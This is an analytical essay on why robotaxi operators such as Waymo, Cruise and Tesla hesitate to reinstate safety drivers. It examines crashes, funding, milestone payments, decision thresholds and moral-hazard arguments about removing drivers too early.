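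Serious crashes explain the closures better than the return of safety drivers does. Cruise and ATG vehicles had each badly hurt or killed someone, and both programs ended. Waymo, Motional and Aurora stepped back for other reasons, and all three survived. On this account, a serious crash forces a program to bring back safety drivers and also ruins its standing with regulators and the public, so reinstating drivers precedes the closure without causing it.

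Two facts weaken this explanation. Argo closed without a crash, and neither ATG's crash nor Cruise's cut off all funding, since ATG later raised $1 billion from outside investors and Cruise borrowed $850 million from GM. The crashes hurt the programs gradually, as they lost months of testing and any firm date for driverless service, until the owners had other reasons to leave.

The third possibility is that survival depended on the backers. Argo and Motional are the best pair for testing this. Each had two large corporate owners with equal stakes, and neither had sold a driverless ride when one of its owners lost interest. Volkswagen let Argo close when Ford stopped funding it. Hyundai bought part of Aptiv's stake in Motional and put in new money, and two and a half years later Motional had a driverless service. The most visible difference between the two cases is what the second owner did,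 though the cars, cities and quality of the software also differed.

Whether a program survived depended more on what else its owner could do with the money than on how rich the owner was. GM and Uber both had billions in cash when they gave up their programs. But GM could buy back its own shares, Ford had electric vehicles to pay for, and Uber was trying to show its first profit. Aurora has no parent with another business to protect, and closing its program would mean closing the company, so its managers have a strong reason to keep raising money for as long as investors will buy the shares.

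This explanation can easily become circular, though. A program closes when its backer stops paying, so every closed program can be described afterward as weakly backed. The explanation is useful only if it rests on evidence of support that was visible beforehand. Hyundai's rescue qualifies because it came before the pause and long before the driverless launch. But GM's $850 million loan looked like the same kind of commitment in June 2024, and GM withdrew six months later.

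Funding conditions also affect whether a program survives. Argo's owners made their choice in 2022, when no robotaxi company had shown that it could earn money. By May 2024, Waymo was expanding to more cities, and Quartz noted that the British self-driving startup Wayve had just raised $1.05 billion. Hyundai therefore had more reason to be patient than Volkswagen had in 2022. But GM decided to leave later still, when there was even more evidence that robotaxis could work, and gave Waymo's progress as a reason.

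Serious crashes and the patience of a program's backers probably both affected whether it survived. A serious crash delays a program, whose survival then depends on how long its owner is willing to wait. Waymo had no such crash, and its owner was willing to wait. Cruise had a serious crash and issued misleading reports, and its owner began cutting its budget within weeks. Bringing back safety drivers mattered much less, except as a sign that the owner faced another wait.

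### Six famous cases

Six programs are too few to measure how crashes or added staff affect the chance of closure. Three of the six ended, including both crash cases. If crashes had no effect and the three had been chosen at random, both crash cases would still have been among them one time in five. Of the four programs that put staff at the wheel or added a second person, two ended. Even if those four were a random sample of such programs, the 95% confidence interval for the closure rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

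The programs discussed here aren't a random sample. People remember Cruise and ATG because of how they ended, and any list that starts from famous failures will make stepping back look more dangerous than it is. There is also some bias in the other direction, because small startups that ran out of money are mostly forgotten, and a few of them may have reinstated safety drivers before they closed.

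Waymo and Aurora both put people back in the driver's seat and later took them out again, which is enough to show that bringing back a driver doesn't always end a program. There may be other such cases. Waymo's 2018 move came to light because The Information found out about it, and a company that put an employee back in the driver's seat for a few months without a reporter noticing would not appear in a table like this one.

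## Why operators hesitate to put drivers back

When Waymo and Aurora put people back at the wheel, few vehicles were involved and the companies had little or no driverless revenue to lose. By the spring of 2026, Waymo had 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel. When some of them began entering construction zones, Waymo changed the software, tightened the limits on where the cars could go and stopped freeway rides, but it did not put safety drivers back on its paid rides. Critics could call that reluctance, but it could also have been the right decision.

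### What an operator should weigh

An operator that sees a warning sign, such as a run of near misses, has to weigh a cost it is sure to pay against one it may never face. It should put drivers back if:

> (reduction in the chance of a serious crash × cost of that crash) > cost of reversal

An operator has to weigh the injuries, fines, lawsuits and lost permits that could follow a crash against the wages, delay, lost revenue and lost confidence that come with reinstating drivers. It also has to compare drivers with its next best option, since a pause or a new software version might reduce the risk as much for less money.

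Safety drivers for a fleet the size of Cruise's, 950 cars, cost about $16 million a month. Suppose a serious crash would cost the operator $1 billion, roughly what Cruise spent in the 200 days when none of its cars drove themselves. The drivers are then worth their wages if they lower the chance of such a crash that month by at least 1.6 percentage points. But if announcing their return also leads investors to withhold $100 million, the drivers have to lower the chance by 11.6 points.

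Cruise had one crash that serious in about 16 months of paid driverless rides, which implies about a 6% chance per month. One crash is a poor basis for a rate, but if safety drivers would have prevented half of such crashes, they would have lowered the monthly chance by about three percentage points. That reduction justifies the drivers' wages but not the lost funding, so an operator's fear of how others will react can matter more than the payroll.

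An operator bears all the losses from putting drivers back but only some of the losses from a crash. Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian it dragged was small next to its other losses, most of which came from how regulators, customers and GM responded. If a car drives through a work zone and hits nobody, the operator may lose nothing, even though the car endangered the road crew and its passenger. A rider whose Waymo drove through the cones in May wrote that he "felt utterly helpless" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). A company that counts only its own losses will put drivers back less often than road users would want.

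Other road users can also be less safe when an operator cuts back service. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. If that is right, every passenger who switches to an ordinary taxi during a pause adds a little risk for everyone else.

### Finding the drivers

An operator that has been running 500 cars without drivers would need 1,400 drivers to staff them again, and would have to recruit and train most of them. Training might take about as long as the 60 days Motional spends training remote staff.

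A software fix can arrive sooner than new drivers. Waymo had new software in every affected car 42 days after its worst day of construction-zone incidents in May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). If Waymo had started hiring on the day of those incidents, its engineers would probably have finished the software before the first class of new drivers finished training. Hiring therefore looks pointless at the time, though it looks more sensible if the fix later fails.

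Keeping a hundred drivers in reserve would cost an operator about $7.3 million a year, which a large company could easily afford, but those drivers could staff only about 36 cars. Waymo already employs specialists for testing and for preparing new cities, and moving them to paid rides would slow its expansion.

### What investors and regulators would conclude

Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4% on January 22, 2026, after its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the first rides in Austin without a monitor aboard, according to Transport Topics (2026). Uber and Lyft shares fell more than 3% before recovering some of the loss. One afternoon's trading is weak evidence of how investors react when a company takes staff out of its cars, but a chief executive who has seen the share price rise after such an announcement will expect it to fall if the monitors return.

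Investors also complain about slow rollouts. *More On Robotaxis*, an August 2026 blog post, quotes the columnist Liam Denning on shareholders' discomfort with Tesla's limited progress on its mass rollout. Musk answered that safety was the constraint.

This fear may be exaggerated. Uber ATG raised $1 billion after adding a second person to each car, and Waymo's return to safety drivers in 2018 did it no obvious lasting harm. But neither company had to tell investors that a driverless business had stopped working.

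Regulators might treat a voluntary return to safety drivers as a sign of responsibility or as an admission that the cars had not been ready. Potter reported that Waymo called its November freeway incidents "largely isolated." The company would have had trouble defending that description while hiring thousands of drivers to guard against more incidents.

Public growth targets also make it harder to put drivers back. In May, the Miami Herald reported that Waymo was providing 500,000 trips a week and aimed to pass one million in 2026, and that freeways and airports were important to its expansion. At the 41 minutes per ride estimated from California's data, staffing the additional 500,000 weekly trips with safety drivers would take about 8,500 full-time employees. If Waymo had put drivers back, it would have had to abandon the target or pay for a workforce that, under its business plan, it would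 never need.

### Cars without a steering wheel

Some robotaxis have no controls for a safety driver to use. Zoox designed its passenger vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, as GM did with the Origin before shelving it. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put dozens of two-seat Cybercabs without steering wheels or brake pedals on Austin streets, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026).

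If a driverless robotaxi starts making dangerous mistakes, its operator can change the software, restrict where the car drives or park it. The operator could also put an employee aboard with a stop button, but stopping is only sometimes the right response. In Cruise's San Francisco crash, the car needed to stay where it was, so a button might have been enough. A car heading toward a road crew at freeway speed may need someone to steer.

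Companies whose robotaxis have no manual controls can still use safety drivers in other vehicles. Zoox has test drivers in conventional cars, and Tesla has an older fleet with steering wheels. The companies can use these vehicles to check new software under supervision, but that doesn't keep a paying service open in the cars without controls. A company that has replaced its whole fleet with such cars loses rides whenever it has a serious problem.

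Waymo's current cars have steering wheels, so it could have put drivers back in 2026.

### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo had approached freeways cautiously. *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) describes millions of freeway miles with a specialist present, in trucks as well as cars. The company then began carrying employees on Phoenix freeways with nobody at the wheel. It did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, nearly two years later.

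Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times on April 11 and 19, 2026. A company safety committee limited freeway driving until staff had improved the cars' information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

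Waymo's safety board decided on June 8 to issue a recall. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also expanded what its remote staff could do if a car entered a closure. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25, five weeks before it announced the return of public rides, so it presumably tested the fix first with no paying passengers on board.

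The fix didn't prevent further incidents. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. California's DMV imposed its freeway ban on November 11, calling Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety."

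News reports differed on whether the order also covered cars with safety drivers. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* and Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reported that Waymo could no longer test or operate on the state's freeways, with no exception for supervised cars. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) was more precise, reporting that the DMV had restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits and that the ban applied to driverless vehicles.

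The permit for testing with a driver is separate, so freeway testing with safety drivers appears to have stayed legal. Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, though neither Potter nor Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, specified whether any of this testing was in California.

Waymo could also have sold freeway rides with safety drivers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply, but it stopped paid freeway rides there instead. Wages would have been less of an obstacle than in the city because cars cover more miles per hour on the freeway. If the average speed rose from 12 miles per hour to 20, a driver at $35 an hour would cost about $3.36 per paid mile, down from $5.60. But Waymo could keep most of those customers without hiring drivers by taking slower routes on city streets.

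Waymo responded to other problems in much the same way. Its cars had been setting off again before school buses finished loading, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists a software update as the remedy. After some cars drove onto flooded roads, Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather limits while engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA.

| Date | Problem | Waymo's response |
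|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Software update |
| April 2026 | Cars drove into flooded roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps |
| April 2026 | Six entries into freeway closures in Phoenix | Temporary freeway limits; better closure information |
| May 2026 | Seven cars entered work lanes in the Bay Area | Freeway pause, then a software recall |
| November 2026 | Three cars entered a closure; another tried to pass police | Freeway pause in all markets after California's ban; testing with specialists |

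### Tesla takes its monitors out

Tesla's service in Austin shows how an operator can make it easier to put drivers back. When the service opened in June 2025, an employee whom Tesla called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat, according to InsideEVs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla had safety drivers at the wheel.

Musk had said repeatedly that Tesla would offer rides without monitors before the end of 2025. Tesla started three weeks late, on January 22, 2026, with what its head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, called "a few unsupervised vehicles" mixed into a fleet that still had monitors. He said the proportion of unsupervised vehicles would rise.

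Electrek reported that Teslas carrying safety monitors were closely following the first of these cars, so Tesla had moved its monitors into chase cars. A chase car costs more than a monitor in the passenger seat because it requires a second vehicle. Someone in it can help after a crash or perhaps order the robotaxi to stop, but can't grab its steering wheel.

By August, Tesla seemed to have removed the monitors. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*, reported that Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced project, had logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor. If those rides were a random sample, Tesla was probably using monitors on fewer than 2% of its trips. Volunteers logged the rides, so the sample wasn't random, but they would have been unlikely to miss a large supervised fleet.

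While Tesla was running a mixed fleet, it still employed monitors and could easily have put more of them back in cars on a bad day, without closing the service or announcing anything. It lost some of that flexibility as the monitors left, and more when it introduced the Cybercab.

In August, a passenger filmed one of Tesla's robotaxis driving through a line of plastic bollards that had stood there since February 2024, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. Tesla launched the Cybercabs a few weeks after this warning. The launch suggests that Tesla did not want to slow down, though a single filmed incident doesn't prove that the fleet needed its monitors back.

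### Escalation of commitment

Managers may also resist putting drivers back because they themselves decided to remove them. The organizational psychologist Barry Staw tested this kind of behavior in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to act as a finance executive at a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while the other half were told that someone else had chosen.

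Staw then told the students that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice and learned that it had gone badly gave the same division about $13 million on average, nearly 40% more than students who got the same bad news about a choice they hadn't made. The other three groups gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

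*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of decades of later research, supported the link between personal responsibility and escalation, and found that many other factors also had an influence. Much of that research used invented business problems like Staw's, in which a student decided alone, with no real money at stake.

*Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) provides some evidence from real companies. It followed California banks for nine years and found that they became more willing to recognize and write off bad loans after senior executives had left. The new executives may simply have been told to deal with the bad loans, but the pattern is what Staw's experiment would predict.

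A chief executive who has promised driverless service by a certain date resembles Staw's students more than a safety committee does. Waymo's committee showed little stubbornness when it stopped freeway driving one day after the May incidents. The parent companies GM, Ford and Uber did not escalate either, and all stopped funding programs that had already cost them hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

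If escalation of commitment matters, a new chief executive should be quicker to reinstate safety drivers than the one who removed them. Cruise brought its drivers back under new management, but California had already taken away its driverless permits, so the new managers had little choice in that state.

### When a safety driver is the wrong answer

A safety driver has a very hard job when the system rarely makes mistakes. Assuming Waymo's fleet drove as much in April and May as in February, with a tenth of its miles on freeways, its cars mistakenly entered a construction zone about once every 270,000 freeway miles. At 50 miles per hour, a full-time safety driver would see one such mistake every two and a half years. Few people could stay ready to intervene for that long, and the NTSB's research after the Tempe crash suggests that they would get worse at it as the software improved.

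Safety drivers can also cause crashes, as one of Waymo's did in 2018, or get hurt when a test car brakes hard.

Pausing freeway service eliminates the danger to freeway road crews, while even an excellent safety driver would sometimes fail to stop a car from entering a work zone. The pause also adds risk elsewhere, because longer trips through city streets take the cars past more pedestrians and cyclists, but Waymo has far more experience on those streets.

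Putting drivers in a few cars wouldn't necessarily have exposed the faults in the new software either. Waymo's public freeway rides had been back for 14 weeks when the three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. If that was the first failure among nearly 4,000 cars, a supervised fleet of 100 driving the same routes would have needed about ten years to encounter a similar one. Waymo could have found problems much faster by deliberately sending supervised cars to construction sites.

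The argument for drivers is that a person recognizes a closed road however a crew has marked it. The Phoenix cars had missed signs, while some of the Bay Area cars had driven between cones to avoid another hazard. Engineers can fix each of these faults without finding the next one, but a safety driver can step in without knowing in advance what will go wrong.

### Telling reluctance from judgment

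Waymo's decision to stop freeway rides in May looks sound, because it removed the risk quickly and did the company little harm. Its return to driverless public rides in July is harder to defend, because one round of fixes had already failed and Waymo could have put specialists back on freeway trips for a few months while it learned whether the second round had worked. Waymo may have had test results that justified the decision, but they aren't in the public record.

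Whether a problem recurs is the best evidence outsiders have for judging an operator's decision to rely on a software fix. If the problem never returns after one fix, the operator probably chose well, but an operator that announces a third fix for the same kind of failure has probably been too confident in software, whatever its motives. The DMV applied this reasoning in its order, which cited the earlier corrective actions and the incidents that happened despite them.

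It also matters whether the company or the state acts first. Waymo imposed its own restrictions in April and May, but in November the state's order took effect six days after the Burlingame incident, and Waymo presented its pause in other markets as an accompanying response.

The strongest evidence of whether operators hesitate out of judgment or reluctance would come from inside the companies. An operator using sound judgment should be able to produce an estimate, made at the time, of how much risk would remain if it reinstated safety drivers, paused service or installed new software. It should also have decided before any incident what would make it put drivers back. If the estimates showed the least risk with drivers, but managers decided against them because of the share price or a launch date, that would be reluctance. If nobody had estimated the effect of drivers, it would be hard to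 call the decision a judgment.

California already requires Waymo to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the state's freeways without drivers. The DMV could also ask Waymo whether it considered safety drivers in July, and why it decided against them.

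## Whether the cost of going back distorts the decision to remove drivers

If putting drivers back is expensive, an operator should be cautious about removing them. Critics of robotaxi companies suspect that operators remove drivers too early even though they dread having to put them back. That could be true, but only if something else is pushing operators to remove drivers early.

### Why a costly reversal should mean a longer wait

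Suppose an operator thinks there is a chance p that its system is ready. If it removes the drivers now and the system is ready, it gains S, mostly in wages saved. If the system isn't ready, it loses R, the cost of reversal. On average it gains p × S and loses (1 − p) × R, so removing the drivers pays when

> p > R ÷ (R + S)

The right-hand side is the operator's removal threshold. If S is $40 million, about a year's pay for the safety drivers of 200 cars, and going back would cost $60 million, the operator should remove its drivers once it is 60% sure the system is ready. If going back would cost $360 million, it should wait until it is 90% sure. The larger figure is plausible, since Cruise spent that much every 67 days in 2024.

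The formula assumes the choice is to remove drivers now or never, but an operator can usually keep them for a few more months and learn more. Ben Bernanke analyzed this kind of choice in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983). A company that waits can still invest later if the news is good, but one that has already invested can't get its money back if the news is bad. Bernanke therefore concluded that only the possible bad news should affect whether a company invests now or waits.

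Suppose three more months of supervised driving would cost the operator $10 million of its $40 million gain and would reveal whether the system was ready. The operator should then remove its drivers immediately only if p exceeds R ÷ (R + 10), which is 86% for the cheap reversal and 97% for the costly one. This threshold doesn't depend on the full gain S, because only the cost of the delay counts against waiting. In practice, three months wouldn't settle whether the system was ready, so the right threshold for the costly reversal is between 90% and 97%.

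Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) shows that a firm that must pay both to enter a market and to leave it will wait for unusually good conditions before entering, then tolerate rather bad ones before leaving. Even small costs produce a wide gap between the conditions that prompt entry and those that prompt exit. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi operator may keep drivers out on evidence that would have been too weak to justify removing them. An operator that is slow to put drivers back isn't necessarily reckless, because the same cost may have made it just as slow to remove them.

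### What pulls the threshold down

All of this assumes that the operator pays the full cost of a mistake, knows that cost, and gets nothing extra for acting early. If any of these assumptions is false, the threshold can be much lower. The gain is fixed at $40 million in the table.

| Situation | Calculation (in $ millions) | Remove drivers when the chance of readiness exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal costs $60 million | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
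| Reversal costs $360 million | 360 ÷ 400 | 90% |
| Same, plus $200 million for removing the drivers | (360 − 200) ÷ 400 | 40% |
| Same, but the $200 million comes only if the system proves ready | 360 ÷ (400 + 200) | 60% |
| Reversal costs $360 million, but the decision makers bear a ninth of it | 40 ÷ 80 | 50% |
| Reversal costs $360 million, but the decision makers believe it costs $60 million | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |

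A milestone payment, M, distorts the decision most. If a backer releases $200 million on the day the drivers leave the cars, the threshold becomes (R − M) ÷ (R + S), or 40%, so removing the drivers can pay even when the operator will probably have to put them back. If the payment is larger than the cost of reversal, there is no threshold, and the operator should remove its drivers whatever it thinks of the system.

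That calculation counts the whole $200 million, which is right only if the operator would never get the money by waiting. If it would get the same sum a year later, and its cost of capital is 10% a year, getting the money early is worth about $18 million and the threshold falls only to 85%. A deadline can therefore affect the decision more than the size of the payment does.

Managers can also have too little at stake. If they would collect the whole gain but bear only a ninth of the loss, it is in their interest to act at 50%, well below the owners' threshold of 90%. A manager who owns a ninth of the company has the same 90% threshold as the owners, because the manager's shares of the gain and the loss are equal. The imbalance comes from bonuses for launching, or from knowing that another company would hire the team if this one failed.

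In the last row, managers remove drivers at 60% because they wrongly believe that drivers can cheaply go back, not because they are greedy, and their company loses $120 million on average. Managers could easily make this mistake if they remember 2018, when Waymo could put people back at the wheel by moving employees who were already in the cars. They could then badly underestimate the cost of a return that requires hiring thousands of people.

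These incentives can influence the decision because nobody can measure p precisely. Roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so an operator would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident of doing better. By the time of its San Francisco crash, Cruise had driven just over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, according to Luu, a blogger who published detailed notes on an investigation of the crash. That is less than 2% of the distance needed. Managers have to rely on their judgment instead, which can shift when hundreds of millions of dollars depend on it.

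These thresholds leave out harm to people outside the company, except where it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost permit. Including that harm raises them only slightly. If an unready system would kill one person, and the company counted that death as an $11 million cost, close to the figure U.S. agencies use, its threshold would rise from 90% to 90.3%. With the milestone payment, it would rise from 40% to about 42%. A company that took full financial responsibility for a death would still remove its drivers far too early if a backer paid it enough to do so. The calculations also leave out the people whom a safe robotaxi would spare from ordinary crashes, who are worse off if the company delays removing drivers from a ready system.

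### SoftBank's $1.35 billion

Cruise had a milestone payment almost seven times as large as the one in the table. Fortune (2018) reported that SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed in May 2018 to invest $2.25 billion, with $900 million at closing and $1.35 billion once Cruise's cars were ready for commercial deployment.

The exact condition for the payment matters, but descriptions of it differ. Fortune wrote of cars that were ready. Weil, the law firm that advised SoftBank, describes a commitment to invest "upon Cruise achieving commercial deployment." When Cruise announced in February 2022 that it had earned the money, it said SoftBank had agreed to pay "when we started operating fully driverless cars," according to Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*. A payment for being ready rewards safety work. Of the three descriptions, Cruise's is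 closest to a payment for removing the driver, which is dangerous because a company can do that whether or not it is ready.

Even so, the money didn't lead Cruise to remove its drivers quickly. Fortune's Term Sheet newsletter (2018) reported that the investors' billions were supposed to pay for a commercial service beginning in 2019. Cruise claimed the milestone more than two years after that, so it either held back despite the $1.35 billion on offer or couldn't make the cars work well enough to try. Either way, it doesn't seem to have taken its drivers out as soon as somebody offered to pay for it.

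Cruise doesn't seem to have been desperate for cash when it removed its drivers. *Cruise to raise $1.35 billion from SoftBank as it readies robotaxis* reported that Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, saw no need for Cruise to raise more from the capital markets in the near term. If GM would have covered any shortfall, SoftBank's money was worth less to Cruise than its size suggests. It is also unclear when Cruise met the milestone. Luu's notes date its driverless ride-hailing in San Francisco from September 2021, while IoT World Today's *GM Ups Stake in Cruise* dates the launch to January 2022. The dates alone therefore can't show whether the payment brought the launch forward.

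IoT World Today reported that SoftBank never made the second payment. In March 2022, GM announced that it was buying SoftBank's stake and would invest the $1.35 billion itself, "replacing a previous commitment made by the fund in 2018" (GM, 2022).

The milestone explains less of what Cruise did after GM took over SoftBank's commitment. When Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022 and then expanded its fleet to 950 cars, SoftBank no longer had any money to release. GM now owned about 80% of Cruise, so it would take most of the losses from a mistake as well as most of the gains. In the model, that should have pushed the threshold back up. But GM also hoped for $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025, and a parent company that wants fast growth can pressure managers without a contractual milestone.

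### The anonymous letter

In May 2022, a person claiming to work at Cruise wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission, which was then deciding whether to let the company charge for driverless rides. The writer called Cruise a "chaotic environment" and raised concerns about cars getting stuck, according to The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*. The commission confirmed receiving the letter nearly two weeks before its decision.

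*Cruise Robotaxi Whistleblower Claims Service Is Buggy, It Launched Too Early* (Nedelea, 2022) reported that the whistleblower thought the service should have stayed in development longer. The whistleblower claimed that employees generally didn't believe Cruise was ready for the public, but that there was "fear of admitting this because of expectations from leadership and investors." No other public document comes so close to alleging that money lowered Cruise's standard for readiness.

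The letter is one anonymous person's word, and The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, couldn't verify that the writer worked at Cruise, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise responded with a survey from that April in which 94% of more than 2,000 employees had agreed with a general statement about safety, as AutoSpies' *Whistleblower Brings Cruise Robotaxi Service Under Review For Safety Concerns* reported. The survey doesn't really answer the letter, because an employee can believe that the company takes safety seriously and still think that the cars need another year. If employees were afraid to speak up, they may also not have answered their employer's survey candidly.

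By May 2022, when the letter was written, the cars had been running without drivers for months and GM had replaced SoftBank. The letter therefore concerns the decision to start charging the public, and the investor with the greatest expectations was GM. The writer was right about the stuck cars. Smart Cities Dive described stranded vehicles, erratic driving and an accident with injuries in the first month of paid service. But a car that gets stuck is a different failure from one that keeps driving with a person underneath, so the letter is weak evidence that anyone at Cruise foresaw the crash 17 months later.

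The California Public Utilities Commission approved Cruise's service on June 2, but only on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (*Resolution TL-19137*, 2022). If Cruise was moving too fast, these limits at least reduced the number of people it could hurt.

### The Quinn Emanuel report

After the October 2023 crash, GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission, is one of the most detailed public accounts of how a robotaxi company behaved in a crisis.

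The report contains almost nothing about whether Cruise removed its drivers too early. Cruise and GM asked the lawyers to find out what Cruise had told regulators, other officials and the press about the crash. The lawyers expressly left assessing the safety of the cars and of Cruise's safety processes to people with engineering expertise.

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the driverless car had dragged the pedestrian. According to Luu's notes, senior leaders met at 12:40 that afternoon, and the safety and engineering teams raised the question of grounding the fleet. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, said no. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

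The leaders who refused to stop in 2023 may have removed drivers too early in 2022, but their refusal doesn't prove it. In October 2023 they had a national expansion to protect, and their refusal fits Dixit's model, in which a company that waited a sensible time before entering still stays in longer than others are comfortable with.

The report also gives an example of a backer being more careful than the managers it funded, rather than pushing them to move faster than they wanted. GM had funded Cruise's rush to grow, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports to federal regulators until GM urged its lawyers to include it.

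The most helpful document would be a readiness review from the winter of 2021 to 2022, with the safety team's own estimate of the remaining risk and the names of the people who accepted that risk. Neither the letter nor the lawyers' report can replace it.

### Tesla's pay plan

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give Elon Musk about 424 million shares over ten years, in twelve blocks. Musk earns each block only if Tesla reaches a certain market value, starting at $2 trillion, and also meets an operating goal. One of these goals is a million robotaxis in commercial operation. The others concern car deliveries, driving-software subscriptions, humanoid robots and profit.

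Tesla could hardly reach a million robotaxis with a paid monitor in each one. At $35 an hour for 16 hours a day, the monitors would cost about $204 billion a year. So the plan eventually rewards removing them, but it doesn't reward doing so in any particular month. The handful of cars that started running without monitors in January 2026 did not bring Tesla measurably closer to a million. Tesla would also struggle to keep a million cars on the road if they weren't ready. The goal therefore works more like the payment in the table that comes only if the system proves ready, which lowers the threshold less.

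The market-value goals may matter more in the short run. Tesla's shares rose on the day Musk announced the first rides without monitors, and a chief executive whose pay depends on the share price has a reason to make such announcements. But Musk had that reason before the plan existed, because he already owned a great deal of Tesla stock.

The dates also do little to show whether the pay plan influenced the removal of the monitors. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, before the board proposed the plan, and removed the first monitors after shareholders approved the plan. Tesla also missed Musk's publicly promised deadline for removing them, so someone was willing to let it pass. To connect the pay plan to the January launch, an outsider would need evidence that Tesla's safety staff wanted the monitors to stay.

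### Widen's moral hazard

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami who practiced corporate and securities law for 17 years, has made the most direct case that developers will remove drivers too soon. He describes the problem as a moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when other people bear part of the harm. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2021 roundtable with Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, he warned that deployment decisions "may be clouded by financial exigency," and said he was worried about Aurora unless it adopted procedures to protect the decision.

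In the filing with which Aurora went public, Widen found promises to act with integrity and "do the right thing," but no clear standard for when Aurora would take the driver out. Aurora might wait until it was very confident that its system was safer than a human driver, or it might launch a less safe system in the hope that it would improve. Widen called the second approach "deployment on hope" and returned to the argument in a longer article, *Automated Vehicles, Moral Hazards & The "AV Problem"* (2023).

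On Tech Refactored, a podcast from the University of Nebraska, Widen went further and argued that companies test without drivers for marketing, because investors read it as a sign of progress. If the system fails with a trained driver at the wheel, the driver prevents the crash that would happen with nobody aboard, and the engineers still learn that the system failed. Widen concluded that driverless testing yields "virtually no additional information."

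Cruise's crash gives this argument some support. Exponent, an engineering firm whose analysis Cruise filed along with the lawyers' report, found that an attentive human driver probably would have hit the pedestrian too, but wouldn't have driven on without checking. The car drove on because its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting that it had stopped in an acceptable place. With a safety driver aboard, the pedestrian would probably still have been hit, but not dragged. Engineers could then have replayed the data in simulation to see what the software would have done next.

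"Virtually no" is still too strong. A safety driver deals with police officers, badly closed doors and confused passengers, often without thinking about it, so a company can't find out whether its remote staff can handle those things until the driver is gone. That justifies running a few driverless cars at low speed for a while, but not a large fleet.

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety engineer who also took part in the roundtable, describes an extreme version of the problem in *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem* (2022). In his scenario, the head of a self-driving company has until December 31 to give a demonstration with nobody in the car. Otherwise, the investors will close the company and the head will lose about $1 billion in expected share value. The company has no safety case, but the head guesses there is a five-in-six chance that nobody will get hurt.

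On those numbers, the demonstration is worth about $830 million to the head of the company, even if a crash would wipe out the shares. It would be a bad bet only if a crash cost that person more than $5 billion on top of the lost shares, and Koopman expects a settlement of a few million dollars, which the company would pay. The company has almost nothing to lose by going ahead, because it will close anyway if it misses the date. An operator that is close to running out of money is therefore far more dangerous than a rich one with the same technology.

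Koopman hints that the story isn't entirely invented, but doesn't name a company. None of the programs that closed clearly fits it. Cruise had GM's funding when it removed its drivers. Argo is a more plausible candidate because it ran its first driverless tests about five months before its owners wound it down, but those tests carried only employees, and there is no public sign that Ford or Volkswagen had made them a condition of further funding. The closest documented case of a company trading supervision for faster progress is Uber's move from two people per car to one in 2017, but Uber still kept a driver.

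### Reasons to doubt the moral hazard

A developer that plans to stay in business has a strong reason to avoid crashes, because a company that isn't reasonably safe probably won't be viable in the long run. Koopman sets out this argument in *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022) and then attacks it, but what happened to Cruise after October 2023 supports it. Vogt resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and GM's eventual withdrawal destroyed most of the value of the remaining shares. These people bore much more than a ninth of the loss.

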